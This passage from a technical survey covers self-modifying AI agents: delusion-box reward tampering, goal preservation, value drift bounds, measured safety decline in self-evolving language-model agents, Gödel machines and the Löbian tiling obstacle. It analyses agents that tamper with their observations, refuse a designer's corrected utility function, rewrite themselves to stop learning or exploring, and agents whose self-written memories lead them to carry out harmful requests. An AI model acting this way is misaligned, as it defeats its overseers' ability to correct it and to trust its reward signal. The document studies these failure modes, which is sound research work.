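An agent that keeps its goals can still cheat in other ways. A chess agent that values received reward might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the program that reports the score. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent set its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward from honest play. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore switches to the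 box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 71% when r is 0.6.

Hibbard's remedy defines utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of his examples, the agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next value of a variable in the world that it normally observes directly. It averages 0.875 points while it watches the world and 0.5 if it feeds itself false observations, so it keeps watching. He supports the approach with two examples and does not claim a general proof.

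### What Theorem 16 assumes

The initial policy has to be exactly optimal. The induction has nowhere to start if the agent only approximates the best policy.

This assumption also removes most of the reasons for rewriting. Any sequence of rewrites produces some pattern of behavior, and a single policy could have prescribed that behavior from the start. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that some optimal policy never modifies itself. An optimal agent therefore cannot gain anything by rewriting itself. A rewrite can raise reward from 1 to 1.1 per step only if the agent was not already optimal, and the theorem does not cover such agents.

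The agent must also know what each rewrite does. In the model, the successor's policy is an explicit part of the action, so the agent can never install a program by mistake. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Their Mars rover did not know that the rock would change its policy, and an agent that builds a helper to run altered code might not classify this as a rewrite.

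Finally, the agent's beliefs and utility function must not depend on rewrites. The same actions in the world must lead to the same observations and the same score, whatever programs the agent has run. The three exceptions to goal preservation that Omohundro listed fall outside the model for related reasons. One is a utility function that rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function is zero, so the score depends directly on a rewrite. Another is a utility function so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable memory, whereas programs in the model take up no space.

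The remaining exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is the most realistic. Suppose an agent owns goods worth 10, a raider can take 5 of them, and the agent would lose another 3 by retaliating. The agent would not retaliate, since that would only add to its losses. The raider knows this and takes the goods. If the agent visibly rewrites its utility function to value retribution, the raider stays away and the agent keeps all 10. Even if one raider in four attacks regardless, the agent ends up with 8 on average, compared with 5 if it had not changed. A realistic agent that could predict the raider's reaction would therefore change its goals in order to serve its present ones. The deterrent works only if the agent will not reverse the rewrite once someone attacks. The rewritten agent does not want to reverse it, because it now values retribution and protects that goal as the original agent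 would have protected its own.

### Actions the agent would never take

The guarantee covers every observation the environment might return, but only for the actions the agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues note that a successor may act badly after histories that the agent should never reach. For example, a chess agent could install a successor that has no sensible replies in positions that arise only after a blunder. This does no harm if the agent never blunders, and the theorem allows it. But if a transmission error turns a good move into a blunder, the successor may play senseless moves where the original program would have recovered.

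In the model, the agent must give every possible observation some probability, however small. A successor that fails after a one-in-a-million observation therefore has slightly lower expected utility than one that does not, and an agent that optimizes exactly will reject it. If the agent considered the observation impossible, the flaw would not lower the successor's expected utility, and the agent might accept it.

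### What irreversibility changes

Everitt and colleagues do not assume that the environment is ergodic (roughly, that the effects of any mistake eventually wear off), so Theorem 16 holds even in environments full of traps. Its proof compares the expected totals of the pairs available now. Falling into a trap just lowers a total, and the proof does not require that the agent get a second attempt.

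But the agent calculates these expectations from its own beliefs, which may be false. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a realistic agent that believes in the wrong environment chooses Hell, and so would any successor it might install. The agent keeps its original goal, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not bound the regret from pursuing that goal with false beliefs.

A perfect optimiser also has no reason to replace its beliefs. Hibbard observes that an agent cannot use its existing prediction model to discover in advance that another model would predict better. It has to update on its history instead. This works if the truth is among its hypotheses. If it isn't, the problem is nonrealizable and updating may not be enough, because it only shifts probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. The agent would predict that a successor with a wider set of hypotheses could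 at best do equally well.

The agent keeps a mistaken goal just as firmly as a good one. Suppose the designers of a chess agent carelessly rewarded it for capturing pieces, which earns it 0.7 per step. They now offer a corrected utility function that rewards winning. The successor would win more games but capture fewer pieces, earning only 0.4 per step by the agent's current utility function. Accepting the correction is worth about 40 to the agent and refusing it is worth 70, so it refuses. Getting an agent to accept such corrections is the problem of corrigibility. Without a solution, designers may be unable to undo their first choice of utility function.

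Learning about values can fail in the same way. Some proposals let the agent's utility function change as it finds out what people want. Suppose a household robot's current function rewards making tea, and the robot expects to learn that the family prefers coffee. Its future self would then make coffee, which is worth nothing by its current function, so the robot does better by rewriting itself to stop learning. The difficulty comes from replacing one function with another. A designer could instead use a single fixed function that weighs several possible goals by their probability given the history. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey along these lines. A realistic agent would have no reason to remove the learning from such a function, because learning is part of what the function rewards.

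A self-modifying agent may also remove its own exploration. Designers often make an agent take occasional random actions to keep it from getting stuck with a wrong model of the world. If the chess agent plays randomly 5% of the time and each random move earns 0.05, its average falls from 0.6 to 0.5725 per step. By its own estimate, a successor that never explores would be worth about 2.7 more in total, so a realistic agent may install one. Everitt and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of realistic agents.

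An agent can permanently give up an action because of a temporary danger. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, and then restores it. They argue that an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code will eventually stop taking that action for good. If the environment later changes so that the action becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent will never find out.

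## How an imperfect optimiser drifts from its goals

Under Theorem 16, an agent's successors do exactly as well as the original program would have, but only if that program always chooses the best option. Tětek and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the result depends on the kind of imperfection. An agent that sometimes chooses an option slightly worse than the best one may end up with a useless successor after enough rewrites. If the agent instead always chooses the best option according to slightly wrong knowledge, its loss may be large from the start but does not grow as it rewrites itself.

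### Four kinds of imperfection

The model is the one from the previous section, with utility between 0 and 1 at each step. Tětek and colleagues define four imperfect agents:

- An **ε-optimizer** chooses an option whose expected total utility is at most ε below the best available. The ε covers the whole discounted future, not a single step.
- An **ε-misaligned** agent optimizes perfectly, but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
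- An **ε-ignorant** agent optimizes perfectly, but its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε.
- An **impatient** agent optimizes perfectly, but discounts by a factor γ that is smaller than the correct factor γ\*.

The table gives the most each agent can lose. The loss at step t is what the agent could still obtain from its situation at that step minus what it will obtain. It is not discounted for the steps already past. In the examples, the highest possible total is 100.

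| Imperfection | Bound on the loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices (Theorem 7) | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | γ = 0.99, ε = 1: 1 at the first step, 100 from step 460 |
| Wrong utility function (Theorem 9) | 2ε/(1 − γ) | γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01: 2 |
| Wrong beliefs (Theorem 11) | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01: 99.5 |
| Wrong discount factor (Theorem 13) | about (2γ\*^k − 1)/(1 − γ\*), where k = −1/log₂γ | γ\* = 0.99, γ = 0.98: 42 |

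(The paper's simplified formula for the last row lacks the minus sign in k, but its exact formula agrees with the one here.) Only the first bound depends on t. When an agent has all four imperfections, its expected loss is at most the sum of the four bounds (Theorem 14), so only the part due to suboptimal choices can grow with t.

### Why bad choices can compound

Theorem 7 follows from how the agent discounts future losses. At the first step, it discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) × δ. An ε-optimizer can lose at most ε after discounting, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this limit doubles about every 69 steps until it reaches 100, the largest possible loss.

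Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the limit. In its environment, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. At every step, the agent replaces its program with the next one in a numbered series. The early programs take action 1 and the later ones take action 0. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, the switch to action 0 can come after step 459, because at the first step the agent values all rewards after that at only 0.99⁴⁵⁹ × 100, or about 0.99.

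Another agent makes a small error at every step, earning 0.99 instead of 1 forever. Its total loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it is also an ε-optimizer with ε = 1.

| Step | Future loss with a steady error | Future loss in the paper's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 201 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 301 | 1 | 20.2 |
| 401 | 1 | 55.3 |
| 460 | 1 | 100 |

The two agents look equally good at the first step. The second even earns more for 459 steps, so nobody could detect its decline from its rewards. In this kind of value drift, the utility function stays the same, but the programs meant to serve it come ever closer to abandoning it.

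The drift is possible because only the first program has to be an ε-optimizer. Program 401 falls 55 units short of the best it could do, whereas an ε-optimizer may fall short by at most 1. An agent with limited foresight could behave in this way. Suppose it examines only the next 459 steps. If it keeps its program, it looks 459 steps ahead again at the second step, notices what would go wrong at step 460 and can avoid it. If it has instead installed a successor that does not look ahead, that successor will not notice the problem.

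Self-modification may not be the cause of these losses, because a single fixed policy could also take action 1 for 459 steps and action 0 afterward, with exactly the same losses. Tětek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an agent that can't modify itself remains an ε-optimizer at every step. That is reasonable if the agent runs the same planning procedure each time, but not if it follows a fixed list of actions. So a rewrite is dangerous because it can remove the procedure that was keeping the errors small.

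The more heavily the agent discounts later rewards, the sooner it can fail. If it may lose up to 1% of the maximum total, it can fail after 44 steps when γ is 0.9, 459 steps when γ is 0.99, and about 4,600 when γ is 0.999. How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that little about later rewards, they lose at most ε by their own standard. But if they introduced discounting only to make planning manageable, a failure at step 460 matters as much to them as one at the first step.

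Theorem 7 also bounds only the average loss over possible observations. In an example adapted from the paper, the agent has a 1% chance of seeing an unusual first observation, after which its successor earns nothing for ever, but the successor works perfectly in all other cases. The expected loss is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, so an ε-optimizer with ε = 1 may install it. An exact optimizer would reject a successor that failed only after a one-in-a-million observation, but an agent with ε = 0.0001 could accept it.

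### Why wrong knowledge does not compound

An agent that perfectly optimizes a slightly wrong utility function satisfies Theorem 16 for that function. Its successors therefore pursue the same wrong function equally well, and the error stays the same size. The bound has a factor of 2 because the agent can overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. Suppose a good action is really worth 1 and a poor one 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may always take the poor action, losing 0.02 per step and 2 in total. At any later step, the remaining loss is still 2.

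Wrong beliefs are much more dangerous, even though the bound for them does not grow either. Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is nearly tight, using an environment with a trap. The agent earns 1 per step until it sees a bad observation, and nothing from then on. One action is safe, while the other has a 2% chance of producing the bad observation. The agent believes that both have a 1% chance, so it may always choose the dangerous one. Its expected total is then about 33 instead of 100. If a bad observation removed only that step's reward, the same false belief would reduce the total by only 2, to 98.

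Once the agent has fallen into the trap, its loss by the paper's measure is zero, the same defect that asymptotic optimality has.

The wrong discount factor can also lead an agent to give up all later reward. An agent that discounts by 0.98 values the next 34 steps about as much as everything after them. It may therefore choose full reward for 34 steps and none afterward over no reward for 34 steps and full reward afterward. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first option is worth about 29 and the second about 71. The difference is the loss of 42 in the table.

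### Freedom to rewrite, typical errors and repair

As in the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can make any rewrite at any step. Tětek and colleagues suspect that an agent in a complex environment could eventually come close to this ability, even with limited means of modifying itself. The theorem also assumes, as that model does, that the utility function ignores rewrites. Penalizing rewrites might slow the drift, but the theorem does not cover that case.

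All four bounds are for the worst possible errors of a given size. In the construction for Theorem 7, all the errors come at the end, where they have little effect on the first program's score. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every imperfect agent will do so badly. For two of the imperfections, they calculate the loss when errors are random and equally likely in either direction. In a simple environment with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, random errors in the utility function reduce the total by 0.5, a quarter of the worst case. In another simple environment, random errors in belief cause a loss of about 11, compared with the bound of 99.5. They prove nothing similar for ε-optimizers. They expect a typical ε-optimizer to drift exponentially under a range of realistic models, but have not proved it.

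An agent that knows it is imperfect might be more cautious. But any reasoning about its imperfection would be subject to the same errors, and Tětek and colleagues leave open whether such reasoning would help.

The bound also depends on whether later selves can repair earlier errors. If every successor were also an ε-optimizer from its own step onward, the loss would by definition never exceed ε. A successor can therefore contain mistakes without starting a decline, as long as it judges its own future as accurately as its predecessor did. If a rewrite damages that judgment, the successor may be able to reinstall the old program but see no reason to. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property* describes a similar decline, in which a learner gives human correction less and less weight while continuing to learn from task reward.

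An outside operator could restore the original program, which the successor does not do. By the second inequality in Theorem 7, restoring it loses at most ε wherever it is still an ε-optimizer. In the numbered series, restoring program 1 at step 460 restarts the sequence and gives another 459 good steps. An operator who did this every 400 steps would get full reward indefinitely. But if program 460 had already destroyed the source of the reward, the restored program could not earn any.

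*MemSkill* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own collection of memory skills and saves a copy after every round. If the new collection does worse than the best one so far, the system goes back to the best. This protects only what the comparison measures, so a decline in safety can go unnoticed if the system compares only success at tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that demonstrating an agent can reuse its memories or skills does not show that changing them was safe unless the evaluation also measures safety.

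### Measured drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether language-model agents become less safe as they modify themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for an unintended loss of safety caused by the agent's own changes. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience, while the model's weights stayed the same. The researchers then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references rather than rules raised refusals to only 66.9%.

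A longer prompt can itself change a model's behavior, so this comparison does not prove that the content of the memories was responsible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents built up memories from harmless web tasks and then faced 100 harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the instructions to match. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents carried out.

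| Model | Before | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The difference for Claude is only five tasks and could be chance, but all five models moved in the same direction and nearly returned to their starting level in the control. Zhao and colleagues examined individual failures and found that the memories mostly recorded how to complete tasks, not when to refuse them. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

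Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Shao and colleagues also studied models that trained on problems they had written themselves, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service job, by contrast, an agent with a growing memory behaved stably until round 60 and then suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had learned from this to connect refunds with good ratings. This was a single run with ten test questions, so the exact timing means little.

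Zhao and colleagues found that unsafe behavior usually rose early and then leveled off without recovering. In their longest run, of more than 800 steps, it rose from about 52% to just over 55%. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would compound to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605), but it assumes that each generation loses the same proportion, which does not fit the leveling off that Zhao and colleagues found.

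A more recent benchmark, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), compares each self-modifying agent with a twin that cannot modify itself. The agents are personal assistants that do ordinary tasks and can revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only on request, when it should have done so by default. For the final tests, the researchers searched for cases in which only the self-modifying agent failed, so the results (316 failures in 720 attempts, against none for the twins) exaggerate the difference. Across all the candidate tasks they tried, the self-modifying agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins in 833 (24%). These figures also come from a search for failures, so they do not estimate how often an assistant would fail in normal use.

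### How closely these agents match the theorem

The language-model agents only loosely resemble an agent in Theorem 7, which chooses each successor by its expected effect on the whole future and comes within a known ε of the best choice. The language-model agents write down a lesson, create a tool or train on new data because it seems useful for the tasks at hand. Nobody has measured an ε for them, and their choices may not be within any useful ε of the best. Most can change only one part of themselves, such as their memory, while the software that runs them stays fixed.

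The experiments also measure something different from the total loss in Theorem 7, which is defined by the agent's original utility function. They count unsafe responses, which designers want to prevent but which may not reduce the agent's own measure of success. In the selected SEABench tests, task completion rose from 35.7% to 47.2% even as safety failures increased. This looks more like an agent pursuing a flawed goal than one pursuing a good goal badly. But these agents are not perfect optimisers, so the bounds for wrong knowledge do not apply to them.

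The measurements therefore neither confirm nor refute the exponential bound, which describes a worst case. They support the weaker claim that changes that help an agent with its present tasks can make it less safe on others, even without an attacker or harmful training data. Much of the drift seen so far is easy to undo, because when the model's weights are unchanged, an operator can recover the original agent by deleting the memories. Changes to the weights are harder to reverse without a saved copy. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model additional safety training, its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

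## Proving that a rewrite is safe before making it

The language-model agents in these experiments change themselves because a change looks useful. A much stricter rule would allow a rewrite only after the agent has proved, from stated axioms, that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that follows this rule and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

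Proof is attractive when mistakes are permanent. Schmidhuber points out that an agent with a single life can't measure how well a program does over a lifetime, because testing even one program would take its whole life. The agent can sometimes use a proof to predict the result without running the test.

### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with an ordinary program, p, which may be far from optimal. One part of p deals with the environment, for instance by means of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine itself. The program also contains the axioms from which these proofs start:

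- hardware axioms, which describe how the machine's memory changes from one step to the next;
- reward axioms, which give the cost of each computation and output and the value of each input;
- environment axioms, which describe how inputs depend on earlier outputs, perhaps only as a set of possible probability distributions;
- the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability theory;
- initial-state axioms, which describe the memory at the start, including p itself;
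- utility axioms, which define the goal, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

There is nothing circular about a program that contains its own description, since a program can include instructions for printing itself.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that each write a proof. A technique can extend its proof only through a few fixed instructions, so it cannot write an invalid step. These instructions let it add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record something the machine has just read from its own memory.

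The searcher gives each technique a share of computing time that depends on the technique's length. If some technique finds a proof quickly, the searcher finds one in at most a constant multiple of that time, but the constant can be enormous. If the programming language has ten instructions and the technique is ten instructions long, the search may take roughly ten billion times as long as the technique alone.

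A technique also proposes a new program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The searcher is looking for a proof of a "target theorem" about it, which has the form

u(state at time t₁ with the switch on) > u(same state with the switch off).

The function u is the machine's present utility function. If the switch is on, the machine hands control to the new program; otherwise it keeps running p, which includes searching for better programs. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and setting the switch take time.

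Once the searcher has proved a target theorem, a routine in p checks that enough time remains before t₁, sets the switch, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control. Only this routine can set the switch. The new program may then rewrite almost everything, including the axioms, the utility function, and the proof searcher.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. Suppose the new program makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast, changes nothing else and returns control to p. The machine can prove that this is worth the time it takes to install, without calculating the utility of installing it or of keeping the old program.

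### What the optimality theorem is relative to

Under Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1, whenever the machine rewrites itself, starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem holds for any utility function that a designer can formalize, provided the axioms are consistent. It follows because the machine can only switch to the new program or continue searching, and continuing to search already includes every other program that the searcher might find later.

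Suppose the present program is worth 100, rewrite A would raise that to 110, and the searcher would soon find rewrite B, worth 120. If waiting for B is worth 118 after accounting for the delay, the target theorem for A is false, because 110 is less than 118. A machine with true axioms cannot prove it, so it does not adopt A.

Unlike Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues, this result applies to agents that start out far from optimal and so could gain from a rewrite. But the rewrite is best only by the machine's own utility function and axioms, and only compared with what its own searcher would have found. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve, because the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and in some environments it can never prove one.

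Like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluates a new utility function using its current one. According to Schmidhuber, it therefore won't switch to a bogus function that would yield large rewards. But if the task rewards only the endless repetition of one action, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### What a false axiom costs

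Theorem 4.1 assumes that the axioms are consistent (they do not contradict one another), but not that they are true. If an axiom is false, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite.

Suppose the hardware axioms describe memory that never fails, but the real memory corrupts a bit about once a week. The machine correctly proves from these axioms that deleting its error-checking routine would save time and raise its total from 100 to 101. It deletes the routine, and a week later a corrupted bit stops the program for good.

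A designer who thinks an axiom might be false would want the machine to weigh that chance against the gain from a rewrite, but the target theorem requires only that the gain be positive. In the table, the present program is assumed to be worth 100, and the machine loses everything if the axiom is false.

| Proved gain | The rewrite pays if the chance of a false axiom is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
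| 1 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% |

The machine would accept all four rewrites. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse, so it could take this risk for no gain.

A false axiom can do more damage if an observation contradicts it. Suppose an environment axiom rules out a certain input, but the input arrives and the machine records its arrival as a theorem. The system is now inconsistent, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The machine can then prove the target theorem for any program, including one that erases the disk.

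Schmidhuber's discussion of error-prone hardware offers a partial remedy, which is to use axioms that state only probabilities. An unlikely observation then need not contradict the axioms, and the proofs can allow for hardware faults. He suggests that this may be the most realistic approach. However, the axioms may still state the wrong probabilities.

Schmidhuber's earlier method, the success-story algorithm, from time to time undid self-modifications that had not been followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory. But the older method could recover from a bad change if its effects were reversible, whereas the Gödel machine has no built-in step for undoing changes. Later designs replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical evidence.

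### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later self-modifications, because they affect the utility of switching now. This correctly describes what the machine must prove, but it is much less clear whether the machine can find such a proof when its successor will also act on proofs. The difficulty comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

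Let S be a consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □A for "S proves A". Proofs are finite strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so S can express □A as a statement about numbers. To trust S about A is to accept

□A → A,

or "if S proves A, then A is true". Löb's theorem is that S can prove □A → A only if it can already prove A.

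The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that refers to itself: within S, L is equivalent to "if S proves L, then A". The proof then assumes that S proves □A → A.

1. If S proves L, it proves □L → A, which is what L amounts to. It also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. So it proves A. This reasoning is simple enough for S to carry out, which gives □L → □A.
2. Combining this with the assumption □A → A gives □L → A.
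3. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so S has just proved L.
4. S can check that proof, so it proves □L, and by step 2 it proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is the false statement "0 = 1". The trust statement then amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1", which means that S is consistent. If S could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

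### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applied Löb's theorem to agents that create successors. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to produce successors that share its important properties, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

Suppose an agent looks after an archive that has no backup, and it takes an action only after proving in a formal system S that the archive will survive. The agent wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses S. It must first prove in S that installing the successor will keep the archive safe.

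The agent knows that for any action b the successor takes, S will prove "if the successor does b, the archive survives", but it does not know which actions the successor will take. To conclude that the archive survives, the agent must infer that such a statement is true from the fact that S proves it. By Löb's theorem, it can make that inference only for statements S can already prove. It would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe.

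This makes a more capable successor almost useless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, by reasoning about how the successor chooses them. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

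The problem remains even if the agent is limited to short proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that there is no real obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs in a formal system S must already believe that S is sound, even though it cannot prove this within S. It should therefore accept a proof in S from any source.

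This works for a proof that already exists. If a second program reports that it has proved A, the agent's designer can let the agent act on the report. But the successor's proofs do not exist yet, so the agent has to reason about all of them at once. This requires using its belief in S as a premise, and a premise that covers every statement makes the system inconsistent.

### Too much trust: the procrastination paradox

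An agent that trusts its successors that much can put off a task forever. Yudkowsky called this problem the procrastination paradox in a 2013 note.

An agent has to press a button at some point, on any day. Each morning it can press the button or leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, but it may leave the job only if it has proved that someone will press the button later. Because pressing takes a little effort, the agent leaves the job whenever it is allowed to.

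The agent reasons that tomorrow's version will follow the same rule, so that version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. If the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so the rule allows it to wait today. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed, although each version had what it accepted as a proof that it would be.

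A workable method therefore needs enough trust for an agent to make harmless rewrites, but not so much that it can delegate forever.

### Losing one level of strength at each rewrite

The simplest way round the obstacle is for the successor to use a weaker system. T₀ is PA. T₁ is T₀ plus, for every statement A, the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. If PA is sound, so is every Tₙ.

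An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can prove that whatever T₉ proves is true. It can therefore approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉, whatever those actions are. That successor can approve one that uses T₈. After ten rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀, which has no trust axioms, so it cannot approve another successor like itself.

The descending levels also solve the button problem. An agent at level 10 can leave pressing the button to the next version, but an agent at level 0 cannot justify further delay and has to press it.

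Starting at a higher level would only delay the limit. A designer could define level one million as easily as level ten, but an agent that rewrote itself once a second would use up a million levels in less than twelve days. Each successor may also be faster and better informed about the world than its predecessor, but it must be able to prove less. For example, T₁₀ proves that T₉ is consistent, which T₉ itself does not prove.

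Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions in which the sequence of agents never ends and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls these constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

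One of these constructions, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. The system contains a symbol κ for a whole number that no axiom specifies. A simple version has this trust rule:

if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

The agent can trust a theorem about κ, but only after it has replaced κ with a number one smaller.

Suppose the archive's keeper may act at step t only if it proves that the archive will survive from step t to step t + κ. The keeper is considering a successor that will take over at step t + 1 and follow the same rule. The successor's proofs will cover steps t + 1 to t + 1 + κ, but the trust rule lets the keeper rely on them only up to step t + κ. If the keeper also proves that the handover at step t is safe, it has covered steps t to t + κ, as its rule requires. (If κ is 0, it has to cover only step t.) The successor can approve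 a third agent by the same argument, so the chain need not end, provided that each agent finds some action it may take.

The system is sound for every ordinary value of κ. When κ is 0, the trust rule is trivially true, so the axioms hold. If the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything the system proves is true for n, so the trust rule holds when κ is n + 1. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the archive survives for any number of steps.

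The agent cannot draw that conclusion itself. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, since the axioms also hold when κ is 0. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* rejects the idea that some late agent in the chain will find out that κ was too small, because an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ.

The method therefore suits goals such as "nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps". An agent using it can't justify putting off pressing the button, because it can infer only "if κ > 0, someone will press it" from its successor's proof that someone will press it. The agent therefore has to press the button itself.

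*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes a rule that requires no unspecified number, for games that an agent can lose. Agent X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can accept itself under this rule because "X can't lose in fewer steps than X" is trivially true. If X makes no immediately losing move, Y can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on for any number of steps.

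This argument assumes that PA is sound, but X never has to prove that assumption. The rule works because it compares the successor with the agent instead of requiring an absolute guarantee. It covers only losses that happen at a definite step. An agent that never presses the button does not lose at any particular step, so the rule would not stop it from waiting forever.

### Acting on what is assertible

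Weaver starts from an easier problem, in which a machine M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own system. M is allowed to take some action once it has established a statement A, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M still can't infer A from the report. It has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

Weaver shows that it is not enough for a designer to let M act on "A is provable" as well as on A. For example, S can prove that, for every number n, it could prove the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". (If the statement is true, a finite check will confirm it, and if it is false, S is inconsistent and proves everything.) But S cannot prove that the statement holds for every n, because it would then be proving its own consistency. So M may know that it could prove each case of a rule and still be unable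 to act on the rule.

Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but it may not infer A from the fact that A is assertible. The logic is also intuitionistic, so the machine may not assume that every statement is either assertible or not. Weaver leaves out both principles because they would let a sentence that denied its own assertibility create a paradox.

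The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible (Theorem 3.1) and that its own consistency is assertible. If the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible (Theorem 3.2). Weaver then adds what he calls the box rule, which lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. The machine can now act on the assistant's report, or on the knowledge that every case of a rule is provable.

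The machine therefore no longer has to prove A before acting on it. It also depends heavily on its axioms being true. Weaver's example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this system is consistent too, although the new axiom is false. But its enlarged version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every statement is then assertible too, and the box rule permits every action.

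A successor that acts for itself is much harder to approve than an assistant that only finds proofs. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by restricting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. He also offers a solution for successors that act, using an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each 1 larger than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible "κ₁ times over", meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on for κ₁ layers. The second agent needs only κ₂ layers, which is one fewer. The first agent can add the missing layer, so it can approve the second, and the second can approve a third in the same way.

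Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so these constants cannot be ordinary numbers. Weaver shows that adding them causes no contradiction. But Theorem 3.2 protects only against false statements that are assertible an ordinary number of times over, so here the goal could be assertible but never achieved. Weaver gives the example of a first agent that knows a slow, sure method and hopes its successor will find a faster one. His conditions don't seem to stop every agent from handing the task to the next, in which case none would ever use the slow method.

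### Probabilities instead of proofs

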